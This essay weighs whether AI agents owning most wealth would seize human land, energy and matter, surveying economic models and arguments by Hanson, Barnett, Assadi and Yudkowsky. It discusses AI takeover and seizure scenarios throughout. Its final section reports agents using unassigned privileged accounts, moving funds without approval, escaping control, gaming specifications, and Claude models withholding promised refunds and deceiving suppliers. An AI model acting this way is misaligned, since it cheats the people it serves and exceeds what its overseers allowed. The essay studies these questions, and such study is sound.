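# Does the small relative value of human holdings protect them from seizure by AI agents?

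## How human holdings could shrink as a share while growing in value

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts on its own, such as by placing orders, negotiating contracts, or writing and running code. Today such agents work for people and firms, who keep whatever the agents earn. Some economists and philosophers have asked what happens if AI agents come to do most of the work in the economy and hold most of its wealth. Human holdings are everything humans own or occupy, including land, company shares, their own bodies and the sunlight that reaches them. In such an economy, these holdings might be worth far more than they are now and still make up a tiny part of all wealth.

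One view is that AI agents would leave human holdings alone because such a small amount of wealth would not repay the cost of taking it. The other is that an agent compares the gain with the cost, not with its own wealth, and that land, energy and matter stay useful to an owner however rich it is.

### Why ownership would come to matter more than work

Most people live from their work, so the scenario needs an account of how work stops paying. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, give one in a small model. Output needs physical capital (machines, buildings, computers, robots) and thinking to direct it. Humans and AI both supply the thinking. If H is the human contribution and AI the machine contribution, the total S is

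S = (βH^ω + (1 − β)AI^ω)^(1/ω)

where β sets the weight of the human part and ω measures how easily AI replaces people. Nearly everything turns on the sign of ω. Take β = ½ and one unit of human work. If ω is −1, S never reaches 2 however much AI the economy adds, because human work remains the bottleneck. If ω is 1, S is the plain average of the two contributions and grows without limit, with people or without them.

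Once AI can replace people at every essential task, the shares of income that go to human work and to AI software both fall towards zero. Firms can copy software onto any hardware they have, so hardware becomes the scarce resource and almost all income goes to the owners of physical capital. Humans would then be rentiers, living off property they own, and nobody would need their labour.

Some economists doubt that the human share of wealth would shrink that far. Growiec and colleagues also work through a case in which AI takes over some essential tasks but cannot do others. People move into the remaining tasks, where their labour is scarce and well paid, and in the long run wages remain a stable share of income. Like several other economists, they base this reasoning on Baumol's cost disease, the tendency of resources to accumulate in activities that resist automation. On this view, people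 keep earning and saving, so their share of wealth need not collapse. The scenario in which it does shrink therefore assumes both that AI becomes a full substitute for human work and that AI agents acquire capital.

### How AI agents could come to own, save and invest

Under current American law, an AI system owns nothing in its own name. At least four states explicitly prohibit legal personhood for AI (Hoel and Aguirre, *The Rights Monster*, 2026). Delaware has come closest to changing this, with a draft bill for companies run by AI agents, but the bill has to wait until the legislature returns in January 2027, according to the law firm Fasken's *Delaware Takes Steps Towards The “AI Corporation”* (2026).

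Delaware's proposed legal entity for AI agents would, on paper, still leave property in human hands. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), the head of the firm Norm Ai and Delaware's Secretary of State, present it as a supervised trial in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. The company could hold and sell property in its own name, at the agent's direction. Under the draft itself, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), the agent is only the manager. The company has a single member, a person or an ordinary Delaware company, with the right to the profits and to anything the company pays out. No AI company may be the member of another. A bill that a Missouri Senate committee heard in March 2026 is more restrictive and would bar AI from owning property and from serving as a company's manager or director, according to KBIA's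 *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026).

Legal ownership of wealth may matter less than who controls it. Growiec and colleagues list several ways an AI could come to manage wealth. Human managers might hand over authority because competitors had done so and profits depended on it. The law might let an AI sign agreements for a parent company. An AI might also act through human "puppets" or outside the law. If the human owner can no longer overrule the agent on what the company buys, sells and keeps, the wealth effectively belongs to the agent.

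We have some reason to expect AI agents to be thrifty. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose an "A-corp", a company that humans would own and AIs would run. They argue that an AI agent, whatever its goal, needs money, energy and above all compute (processing time on computer chips), without which it cannot run. They therefore expect the AIs in charge to conserve the company's resources, and companies that waste theirs to run out of money and disappear. Arbel and colleagues are concerned with making AI agents accountable for harm, and they make no claim about saving rates. Still, an agent with a distant goal and no household to support has little reason to spend early.

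It is harder to explain how AI agents would get their first capital, since humans begin with all the wealth. An agent that earned wages could save from them, but copies of an agent cost little to make, and competition among the copies could push wages down to the cost of the power and hardware they run on. The economist Robin Hanson (2016), in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, expects roughly this for brain emulations, which are computer models of particular human brains. He pictures trillions of them earning near-subsistence wages, while humans live in comfortable retirement on their investments in the emulations' economy. For AI agents to become the main owners, somebody has to give them capital, their wages have to stay above running costs long enough for savings to build up, or they have to keep the profits of the companies they manage.

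### The arithmetic of a shrinking share

Suppose humans start with 80 units of wealth and AI agents start with 20. After inflation, human wealth grows 5 percent a year and the agents' wealth grows 30 percent a year.

| Year | Human holdings | AI agents' wealth | Human share of all wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| 10 | 130 | 276 | 32% |
| 20 | 212 | 3,801 | 5.3% |
| 30 | 346 | 52,400 | 0.66% |
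| 40 | 563 | 722,000 | 0.08% |

The human share falls to about 5 percent after 20 years and to under 0.1 percent after 40. Over those 40 years, human holdings grow sevenfold and no one seizes any property.

AI wealth starts at a quarter of human wealth and grows 30 percent a year, while human wealth grows 5 percent. The ratio of AI to human wealth therefore grows each year by a factor of 1.30/1.05, or about 1.24. It passes 1 in the seventh year and doubles every three and a quarter years. The human share after t years is 1/(1 + 0.25 × 1.24^t), which tends to zero. Any lasting gap in growth rates has the same result, and a smaller gap only slows the decline. If human wealth grew at 29 percent, the share would still tend to zero, but it would take some 560 years to reach 5 percent. Thirty percent is modest compared with Hanson's suggestion that an economy run by robots might double every month,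 rather than every fifteen years or so as it does today.

Such a gap can open even if humans invest as well as AI agents do. Suppose both earn 30 percent a year and AI agents reinvest everything. Humans who start with 80 units earn 24 in the first year, and if they spend 20 and reinvest 4, their wealth grows by 5 percent. If they keep spending a quarter of their wealth every year, after forty years they spend about 140 units a year, seven times what they spent in the first year, but hold less than a tenth of one percent of all wealth.

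That result depends on human spending rising in step with human wealth. If humans kept spending 20 units a year, that amount would soon be trivial compared with their income, and their share would settle at 40 percent. Their share therefore shrinks toward zero only if they permanently earn lower returns or keep spending a steady fraction of what they own.

Growiec and colleagues describe a "dual human–TAI economy", where TAI stands for transformative AI, able to do every economically valuable task better than people. They expect that, as long as the AI respects human property rights, both sides will accumulate capital but the human share will shrink to nothing. They do not derive this result, and their framework deliberately leaves preferences, including saving habits, open. They picture a "relatively stagnant" human economy beside a booming AI one. Humans who held shares in the AI economy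 and reinvested the returns would fare better than that.

The example also treats humanity as one owner. Growiec and colleagues cite a Gini coefficient of 0.75 for wealth in the United States and above 0.9 for publicly traded stock, on a scale where 0 means that everyone owns the same amount and 1 means that one person owns everything. People who own nothing would not gain from a sevenfold rise in the total. Hanson warns that humans without enough assets, insurance or charity could starve even while the economy grew faster than ever before.

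### What a small share leaves out

By year 40, human holdings are 0.08 percent of all wealth. People on both sides of the debate over whether humans would be safe often confuse this share with two other quantities.

The absolute value of a holding is what it is worth to a would-be taker, regardless of how much the taker already has. A stretch of desert covered in solar panels yields the same power whether its owner is rich or poor. Market price is only a rough guide to absolute value. An agent that wanted the ground under a town but had no use for the houses would value the town below its price. Company shares are worth something only while courts honour them, but the companies' factories would still be useful if courts stopped doing so. A holding's absolute value can rise while its share of total wealth falls, and a falling share does not by itself push absolute value towards zero.

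Human holdings can also be measured against the wealth of a single agent that might take them. If one agent owned all the AI wealth in year 40, human holdings would add 0.08 percent to its fortune. If the same AI wealth were divided evenly among 1,000 agents, each would have about 722 units, and the 563 units in human hands would equal more than three quarters of each agent's wealth. Among 10,000 agents, human holdings would be nearly eight times the wealth of each. The human share of all wealth is the same in all three cases, so an argument that human holdings are too small to notice has to specify whose wealth they are being compared with.

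The human share also depends on whether it is measured in wealth or land. In Hanson's scenario, emulations crowd into a few dense cities and humans control most of the rest of the Earth, so humans could hold a very small part of the world's wealth but most of its land.

### Outgrown, bought out or seized

AI agents outgrow humans when their wealth rises faster, as in the example, even if humans keep all their land. They buy humans out when humans willingly sell their property for full payment. The sale itself does not change the human share, since land worth 50 units becomes 50 units of money or stock. But a later fall in the value of money or stock would hurt the sellers in a way that it would not hurt someone who had kept their land.

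Seizure is taking a holding without its owner's consent or full payment, by force, fraud or a change of law. An agent with enough influence over a legislature could cancel human shareholdings without violence. Taxes and rising prices can also drive owners out, which sometimes comes close to seizure.

Growiec and colleagues suggest that AI may seize human holdings after the AI economy outgrows the human one. The two economies might come into conflict over energy, land or minerals on a finite planet, and a sufficiently capable AI might then disregard human property, capture all physical capital and set human incomes at any level, possibly zero. Growiec and colleagues make an exception for an AI economy that operates entirely in space.

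Hanson draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same disproportion. His emulations "could easily buy the rest of the Earth" but "don't care enough to bother", beyond securing energy, raw materials and cooling for their cities. That exception is large, because much of the dispute is about energy and raw materials. He is also describing a purchase by minds copied from human ones. Seizing land could take more or fewer resources than buying it, so a lack of interest in buying human land does not show that nobody would seize it.

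## The case that a small share is not worth taking

Hanson's brain emulations, which he calls ems, have little interest in buying up the Earth. He expects a typical em to run about a thousand times faster than a person. A signal that takes a tenth of a second to travel halfway round the world would seem to such an em to take more than a minute and a half, so ems gain a lot from living close together in cities. Most of them work and relax in virtual reality, and an em with a robot body would stand about two millimetres tall, so a farm a thousand kilometres from the nearest em city has little to offer them.

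So the ems ignore land they have little use for. Their wealth hardly matters, since a poor em would have no more use for the farm than a rich one.

Hanson makes an exception for energy, raw materials and cooling, which partly supports the opposing case because human land contains all three. He expects this economy to double every month, which would make it about 4,000 times larger after a year. Unless its use of energy and metal grew far more slowly than its output, the cities would soon need supplies from well beyond their own land. Hanson writes of "ensuring" those supplies, which could mean buying them or taking them.

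### Humans as retirees

Hanson compares humans in a world of ems with retired people today, whom younger people rarely kill for their property, and calls it a "reasonable hope" that ems would treat humans the same way. In a passage of *The Age of Em* that the economist Bryan Caplan criticized in an Econlib exchange (2016), Hanson gives two conditions, neither of which depends on how much humans own. Ems may be reluctant to seize human property if they depend on the same legal, financial and political systems as humans, or closely connected ones, and if they keep many direct social ties to ordinary people.

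Hanson also expects humans to have allies among retired ems. In his account, em minds become less flexible after a subjective century or two of work, and the ems then retire and live more slowly. These retirees would face the same dangers as humans and share their interest in a stable society. He sees wars and revolutions among the ems as the main threat to both groups.

Caplan objected to Hanson's forecast on the grounds that small risks add up quickly when ems live through millennia in one human year. Hanson replied that he could not offer as much reassurance as Caplan had read into it, because the age of em might last only a year or two and he could say little about what comes after. Citing the retirement picture as a reason to expect safety for a human lifetime therefore goes beyond Hanson's claim.

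A small share could still support a comfortable life. In another exchange on Econlib, Hanson thought the "tiny fraction" of future humans who are not robots would perhaps keep a high standard of living while most of humanity's descendants lived near subsistence. Caplan agreed, because although wages would fall to subsistence for humans and robots alike, humans would own land, capital and vast numbers of robots. Their comfort would therefore come entirely from property, and would last only as long as others respected their ownership.

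### Why an AI might earn instead of take

Matthew Barnett makes a more general argument that does not depend on minds copied from human ones. Barnett works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. He considers an AI that wants power or resources and has no affection for people. If the law lets it own property and sell its work, it can take a job and buy what it wants. Greater ability would also make this lawful route more rewarding, because an exceptionally able AI would earn exceptionally high wages.

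Seizing power is riskier than compromising. The plan may fail, or someone may discover it early, and every ally the AI recruits makes discovery more likely. An AI that fails could lose its property or be shut down. War also destroys things that either side could have used, so there is usually some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. Barnett concludes that a well-informed AI would usually compromise, even if its goals had nothing in common with human ones.

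His colleague Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, applies similar reasoning to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that cares only about the number of paperclips in the world. It could work, invest and spend its money on paperclips. It might prefer to own everything, but it would have to weigh that against the risk of a failed revolution.

This argument depends on there being many AIs, none of which can win alone. Assadi accepts that an AI able to kill everyone by itself and rebuild the economy within days would have no practical reason to hold back. He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AIs rapidly improve their own software, at 5 to 10 percent. This is his personal judgement, and he calls the data behind such forecasts extremely noisy.

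Barnett does not treat peace as certain either. He told a critic that he puts the chance of misaligned AI directly causing human extinction at around 5 percent, assuming transformative AI arrives this century. That figure excludes outcomes in which people survive but lose most of what they own.

A settlement that avoids war can still be a poor one for the weaker side. If AIs could threaten people at little risk to themselves, people might hand over a great deal without a fight. Barnett accepts that such extortion could happen, but expects AI to create so much wealth that people would still be better off than if it had never existed. People could be better off in that sense without their property being secure. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, he defines a peaceful transition more strictly, excluding one in which AIs steal all of humanity's wealth.

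He borrows a comparison with the landed aristocracies that dominated societies before the Industrial Revolution to illustrate the peaceful outcome. The comparison fits the early years of an AI economy better than the later ones, because those aristocrats owned almost all the capital and controlled politics, whereas humans in the shrinking-share scenario would own almost none of the capital and might have lost political control too.

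### The shrinking prize, step by step

Barnett has also argued that if humans owned 0.001 percent of all wealth, taking it would bring the AIs so little that even a small cost could make it a bad idea. He points out that the rest of the world could already join together and take everything from a single person, a small town or a small country. Law and morality help to prevent this, but he thinks that it would often not be worthwhile even for purely selfish people, because they would have to organise the theft and perhaps fight the victims.

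He makes a related point about hunter-gatherers. They get in the way of almost nobody's plans today, though they would get in the way of many if they ran the major governments. As a group loses influence, it becomes easier to harm, but others also have less reason to harm it. This argument applies to attacks meant to remove an obstacle, but someone who wants the land under a forest has a reason to clear it whether or not the people living there have any influence.

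The full reasoning runs as follows:

1. Seizure has a cost. The agents must plan it, agree on how to divide the proceeds, overcome resistance and accept some risk of failure.
2. The same effort could go into building, research or trade, all of which pay well in a fast-growing economy.
3. As that economy grows, human holdings become small beside everything else the agents could gain.
4. Eventually the holdings are worth less than the trouble of taking them, and a rich agent leaves them alone.

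In the earlier example, where human wealth grows 5 percent a year and the AI agents' wealth grows 30 percent, the prize shrinks fast by this measure. In year 10, the agents need about a year and a half of growth to gain as much as humans own. In year 20 they need two and a half months, and in year 40 about a day.

Suppose that seizing everything humans own would disrupt trade and set the agents' growth back by a week. In year 40 they would lose about 3,600 units to gain 563, so they would do better to leave humans alone. In year 10 they would lose about 1.4 units to gain 130, so seizure would benefit them. On these numbers a small share protects humans, but only after about 31 years.

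The result depends on seizure using up more resources as the agents grow wealthier. If it always used up 50 units of robots and fuel, the agents would gain from it in year 10 and gain even more in year 40, because human holdings would have grown in absolute value.

The argument that agents would have better opportunities elsewhere also depends on a limit to how much they can do at once. A person with one pair of hands has to choose between robbing a neighbour and running a business. Agents that can copy themselves and build more robots could do both, unless they were short of something both activities used, such as energy or computer chips.

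AI agents may risk more by seizing human property as they grow richer, because they have more to lose. In Filan's podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi observed that weaker groups can do a lot of damage in a war they go on to lose, as insurgencies show, and that humans might destroy things the AIs valued "on our way out". Filan added that the more valuable the AIs' property became, the easier it would be for humans to destroy something valuable. He also raised the likely reply that AIs might become much better at protecting their property. Assadi called the question complicated and did not base his case on it.

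### Holders of the view who rely less on size

Assadi concludes that humans would be safe, but his argument does not depend on their share being small. He asks why the other 49 American states do not take all of Alaska's wealth, which he estimates at roughly $1 trillion excluding federal property. They could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they could easily win a civil war. Split among some 340 million Americans, it would come to about $3,000 each, which many people would be glad to have. Assadi attributes some of the restraint to other Americans' concern for Alaskans, but he gives most weight to the fear that whoever takes part could be the next victim.

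He expects the same fear to protect humans who live purely from property. His proposal differs in this from a similar one by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, which, as he describes it, assumes that AIs will still want to buy human labour. Filan was not convinced that the Alaskan case applies. He said that Alaskans are much like other Americans and do useful work, whereas humans in this scenario would produce nothing and would face AIs far more capable than themselves.

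Hanson later makes a related argument in Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, where he considers a mild revolution in which AIs take only their own freedom. Because competition among copies would keep AI wages near subsistence, the right to an AI's earnings would be worth little, and humans could give it up and still do well on their other assets. In this argument, the thing of small value is the AIs' labour, and humans are the ones with no reason to fight for it.

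He then considers a "grabbier" revolution, in which a coalition of AIs and their allies takes the other assets as well. Such revolutions have happened before, he writes, and any coalition that believed it had enough force might attempt one. Working adults today could in principle kill all the retirees and take their property. He thinks they refrain mainly because they fear punishment, social disapproval, and starting a series of revolutions in which they might become targets.

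Retired people own a great deal, so their safety can hardly come from having too little to steal. If legal and social penalties protect them, humans in an AI economy would need similar penalties that worked against AIs.

### Plenty of resources elsewhere

Some writers make the human share look even smaller by comparing the Earth with the rest of the Solar System. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in a speech covered by TelecomTV's *Moonshot*, predicted that AIs would recognise that most resources lie outside the Earth's "thin film of biosphere". The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. A Dyson swarm, a hypothetical shell of collectors around the Sun, could capture nearly all the rest, and an agent that owned one would gain proportionally almost nothing by also taking the light that reaches the Earth.

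Schmidhuber expects robot factories in space to copy themselves and AIs to spread through the galaxy over millions of years. He said humans will not "play a big role there" and was untroubled by this, according to Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s*. The physicist Frank Tipler's *AI's Will Save Us All* (2015) gives a reason why AIs would have space largely to themselves, which is that humans are not adapted to living away from the Earth and AIs are.

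The argument that AIs will leave human holdings alone because they will expand into space depends on the assumption that an agent with access to space loses interest in the Earth. But an agent can expand in both places, and its first factories, power stations and launch sites would have to be on the Earth, where the minerals and sunlight are closest. Comparing human holdings with the whole Solar System makes sense only once AIs have built a large economy in space, and the holdings would have to survive until then. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, also disputes the comparison, arguing that rich owners do not give up possessions merely because those are a small part of their fortune.

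Critics have pointed out to Barnett that the Earth itself could supply material for a Dyson swarm. The planet contains about 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms of it, whoever owns the surface. Barnett replied that the economy would have to grow a great deal before it could take the Earth apart. By then, he said, people might have uploaded themselves to computers or be rich enough to pay for a habitable shelter. He specified that their wealth would have to be sufficient in absolute terms, whatever fraction of the total it was.

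## The case that land, energy and matter stay worth taking

Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, answers people who expect AIs to leave the Earth alone because the Solar System is so large. He imagines that superintelligences, AIs far more capable than people at almost everything, have built a Dyson swarm. To keep the Earth lit, they would have to leave a hole in the swarm and give up the Earth's share of the Sun's light, about one part in 2.2 billion of their energy income.

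He applies the fraction to the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, which he puts at $170 billion. The result is $77. Arnault would never miss $77, but he does not hand it to a stranger who asks. He might spend it on a very expensive biscuit, but only if he wanted one.

A superintelligence collecting the Sun's energy could spare the Earth by leaving a hole in its collectors for sunlight to pass through, which would take only a tiny share of the Solar System's energy. But closing the hole would give it slightly more energy for its goals. If it had no interest in humans and nothing to gain by trading with them, it would have no reason to keep the hole open, however small the loss.

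Some readers objected to the comparison. One estimated that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, around 0.1 percent of his fortune, so it would have been right to expect him to spare a little for the less fortunate. Yudkowsky's narrower claim is that Arnault gives to causes he has chosen, and a particular stranger still cannot expect the $77. An AI that cared slightly about humans would be a different case, which the essay sets aside.

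Another reader pointed out that humans would be asking to keep something they already have, which people usually find easier to grant than a gift. That difference matters in law and morals, but an agent that counts only its energy loses the same amount either way. With a swarm of collectors, leaving humans alone would also take more effort than harming them. Nobody owns the space between the Sun and the Earth, and agents could darken the planet merely by adding collectors, without landing on it or fighting anyone.

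### What a gap in the swarm would cost

The figure of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ is the fraction of the Sun's light that the Earth intercepts. If r is the Earth's radius (about 6,400 kilometres) and d its distance from the Sun (about 150 million kilometres), the planet blocks a disc of area πr² on a sphere of area 4πd², so the fraction is r²/4d².

That figure is for a hole just large enough for the Earth at one moment. The Earth moves, so the hole would have to move with it, and collectors would have to turn edge-on as the planet passed behind them. Leaving a permanent ring open along the Earth's whole orbit would need less steering but would let out nearly 100,000 times as much light. The ring is a strip 2r wide and 2πd long, so its share of the sphere is r/d, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵, which is 4d/r times the moving hole's share. The same share of Arnault's fortune is about $7 million.

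Both figures treat the Sun as a point of light. If the collectors orbited at Mercury's distance, the beam from the Sun's whole face to the Earth would still be about 850,000 kilometres wide there. Leaving a permanent ring of that width open would give up about 0.7 percent of the swarm's energy, or $1.2 billion on Arnault's scale. An agent that does not care about humans would already refuse at $77, so the higher price changes nothing for it. The higher price matters more to anyone hoping that an AI with a faint concern for humans would spare them because it would give up almost nothing by doing so.

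### How much there is to take

The prize looks different when set against what people use:

| | Power in watts |
|---|---|
| The Sun's total output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ |
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| All human energy use today | 1.8 × 10¹³ |
| All human bodies | 8 × 10¹¹ |

An agent that took over the sunlight reaching the Earth would gain nearly 10,000 times as much energy as people now use from all sources, even though that sunlight is a tiny fraction of the Sun's output.

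The last row is Yudkowsky's figure of 800 gigawatts, or 100 watts a person. He uses it to argue that an AI that wanted people to live could sustain them on a small part of the Earth's sunlight, however large the Solar System is. Growing food the ordinary way takes more. If crops turned 1 percent of the light that fell on them into food, people would need about 80 trillion watts of sunlight, a twentieth of one percent of what reaches the Earth. Humans occupy far more than they need, so even an agent that meant to keep them alive could take a great deal.

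Land gives access to that light. A panel that turns a fifth of the sunlight into electricity yields about 36 watts per square metre, averaged over day, night and the seasons. Panels covering an area the size of Spain would match all the energy people use today. If AI agents started at that level and their energy use rose by 30 percent a year, in step with their wealth in the earlier example, they would need panels on all the land on Earth after about 22 years. By then the human share of wealth would be between 3 and 4 percent.

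More efficient machines would delay that date, as would solar panels at sea or in space. But the growth that makes human holdings look negligible also creates the demand for the land. The agents could meet that demand by renting or buying, and the rising price would make human owners richer, but it would also make their land more worth stealing.

The oceans also contain deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fusion reactors could burn, holding about 1.6 × 10³¹ joules. That is half a day of the Sun's output, so it would hardly interest the owner of a finished swarm. An economy confined to the Earth would have more use for it, since it equals almost three million years of the sunlight that falls here. But fusion would add heat to the planet, and extra heat equal to 1 percent of the Earth's sunlight would warm it by roughly 0.7 degrees. Solar panels mostly use light that would have warmed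 the ground anyway, so agents that wanted to keep their machines cool would have some reason to prefer sunlight, and therefore the land to collect it.

The Earth looks least negligible as a source of matter. It has about 0.2 percent of the mass of all the planets, which is far larger than its share of the sunlight. Most of the remaining mass is in Jupiter and Saturn, which consist mainly of hydrogen and helium. The Earth has half the mass of the four rocky planets.

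Lifting a kilogram clear of the Earth takes at least 63 megajoules, against 9 for Mercury, so agents might well begin elsewhere. Energy would be less of an obstacle later, since pulling the whole Earth apart against its own gravity would take about a week of the Sun's output. Human bodies make up less than one part in ten trillion of the Earth's mass, so an agent seeking matter would have little interest in the people themselves, but they would be living on the matter it wanted.

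### Why gains from trade do not settle the matter

People who expect peace often appeal to comparative advantage, the economist David Ricardo's finding that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours to make either batch.

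If each country makes its own 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50. If Freedonia instead makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, each country still has 30 of each, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania works 45. Sylvania is slower at making both, but it gives up fewer buns for each hot dog it makes, so Freedonia gains by buying hot dogs from it.

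Ricardo's result compares trading with not trading. It assumes that each country keeps its land and people, so it does not compare trading with taking over the other country. Trade saves Freedonia one hour in 26. If Freedonia could work Sylvania's fields with its own machines and save five hours, the fields would be worth more to it than the trade, before counting the effort and losses of conquest. Yudkowsky makes the same point about Europeans in the Americas, who did not necessarily stand to gain more from the inhabitants' labour than from their land.

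Comparative advantage also does not ensure that a worker can earn enough to live. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but their work often earned less than their hay cost, and many were slaughtered. Suppose an AI running on one watt could do the work of a person whose body needs 100. Nobody would pay the person more than that one watt costs, so a full day's work would buy about 1 percent of the food energy the person needs.

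Humans would face a similar problem if they tried to sell something other than labour. Yudkowsky compares humans who hope to trade for their sunlight with someone who plans to get $77 from Bernard Arnault for an Oreo. Even if Arnault badly wanted the Oreo, he would buy it from the cheapest seller. To keep their sunlight through trade, humans would have to use it to make something the superintelligence valued more than what it could make from the same light.

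This shows that trade does not guarantee safety, but not that seizure would be profitable. Humans would still have land to rent out, and an agent that needed it could pay the rent. Its choice would depend on whether renting cost less than seizure, and Ricardo's result has no bearing on that.

### Property is easier to steal than work

In most rich countries today, well over half of all income comes from people's work, which an invader cannot easily take. Skilled people flee, hide what they know or work badly under guard, and a war kills some of them. The invader also loses a trading partner. It could seize farms and mines, but these are usually worth less than what it would destroy, so a powerful country generally does better by trading with a weak one.

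This calculation changes if AI agents can do all the work. Take a country that produces 100 units a year, 60 from work and 40 from property. An invader that drove the people out and kept the property would gain at most 40 and lose whatever it had earned by trading with them. Suppose AI then raises output to 1,000, nearly all of it from land, machines and energy. The invader could run these with copies of its own agents, so it would lose almost nothing by getting rid of the inhabitants. Conquest could bring it nearly all of the 1,000, rather than the part it would get through trade.

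Owners can wreck their machines before giving them up, but land and sunlight are harder to spoil, and nobody can hide them or carry them away. Land and sunlight are also what an AI economy would need most, so they are particularly good targets for seizure.

### Whether some agent must want everything

Yudkowsky acknowledges that his argument relies on at least one superintelligence continuing to find uses for more energy. If they all stopped at a few gigawatts, none would build a shell around the Sun. He expects at least one to continue, just as some people are as ambitious as Elon Musk even though many are not. AI that gives up easily cannot cure cancer, he argues, so some developer will always profit from building a more persistent one. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another.

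Yudkowsky compares persistence in an AI with Stockfish, a chess program that fights for every pawn though it has no feelings about pawns. A programmer could make it give some away once a win was certain, but that would make the program more complicated. He thinks training AI on ever harder problems produces the same persistence by default.

Stockfish also illustrates the weakness in this argument. It never tries to get a second chessboard or a faster computer, because its goal ends with the game. A company could earn a great deal from agents that worked relentlessly on the tasks it set and wanted nothing beyond them. Commercial pressure clearly favours that tenacity, but it does not clearly favour agents that want the whole output of the Sun.

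Yudkowsky also makes a more technical argument about satisficers, agents that look for a good enough result and then stop. A lazy agent of this kind might find that building a servant that isn't lazy takes the least effort, and nothing in its goal rules this out. He adds that training may give an AI a jumble of desires, and if even one has no limit, the AI will want a little more energy forever.

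The argument about satisficers shows that creating an unlimited agent is compatible with having a limited goal, but not that a satisficer would choose to do it. The unlimited agent might take the satisficer's few gigawatts as well, so a cautious satisficer would have a reason to build something else. The argument about many desires seems stronger, though it rests on a guess about what training produces.

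In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) examines a more general version of the premise, that power is useful for almost any goal and that capable agents will therefore seek it. Using a formal model of decision-making, he finds some truth in this but doubts that it predicts much, because we cannot always rank an agent's options by how much power they give without knowing what the agent ultimately wants. He finds it easier to predict the behaviour of agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. If AI agents owned almost everything, this exception might apply to a single agent that owned most of it, but probably not to ten thousand equally rich agents.

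Yudkowsky's conclusion would follow from a single agent with unlimited wants only if the other agents could not or would not stop it. Agents content with a few gigawatts would have some reason to try, since its swarm of solar collectors would take their light too.

### Whether today's agents pass up small gains

Yudkowsky's own evidence was the behavior of o1, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. When the target of a security exercise failed to start, an early version of o1 worked around the fault and got the answer anyway. AI agents under test have since gone further, breaking into real companies' systems. Such persistence is common, but it is weak evidence of whether an agent would take something it didn't need.

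*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten AI models on seven office tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, the agent could cover a budget shortfall by moving credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, it could submit a job through a higher-privilege account it had not been assigned. The agents took such shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent, and two of Google's Gemini models accounted for two thirds of those runs.

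Most agents usually left other people's resources alone, even when taking them would have helped. When the researchers blocked the official procedure, the rate at which agents took these resources rose by 15.7 percentage points. Telling the agents that success was critical had no comparable effect. This seems to support the view that agents are less tempted to steal when they can get what they want lawfully. It also suggests that the risk could rise once agents had bought all the land for sale.

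Azarm and Wei (2026), in *SysAdmin*, had AI models run a simulated computer system and counted cases where they gathered resources or escaped control in ways the job did not require. The corrected estimates ranged from zero to about 5 percent, depending on the model. Other faults were more pronounced, including specification gaming, in which a model follows the letter of its instructions but defeats their purpose.

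Agents behave very differently when people tell them to make as much money as possible. Vending-Bench, a benchmark by the company Andon Labs, has a model run a vending machine business for a simulated year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a version with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who ask for refunds. The only score is the money left at the end. According to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 promised a refund to a customer who had bought an expired Snickers bar, then kept the money, reasoning that "every dollar matters". It finished the year with $8,017.

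Its successor, Claude Opus 5, was just as reluctant to pay refunds. It paid out $8.54 over six runs against rival models, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). In one run it reasoned that ignoring the emails would save money and carried no clear penalty. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds and still won, so refusing every small payment was not the most profitable approach. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), all three models deceived their suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol, which made the most money, kept goods it had not paid for.

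The price of a chocolate bar is about as small relative to $8,017 as a small town might be relative to a very rich AI's wealth, and these agents kept the money. The resemblance is limited, because the customers were simulated, nobody punished the agents, and the instructions told them to maximise profit. But those instructions matter for Yudkowsky's premise, because an agent need not develop unlimited wants by itself if its owner can give it an unlimited goal in one sentence, and many owners would like to get richer. Instructions can also set limits. TechRepublic mentions research in which an explicit rule against coercion reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested.

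An agent's respect for limits may weaken with time. *BioBlue* (2025) reports that language models can begin by balancing several goals and respecting limits, then drift over long interactions towards maximising a single measure without bound. Vending-Bench runs and office tasks last for a simulated year at most, so they are a poor guide to how an agent would behave after decades of owning property.

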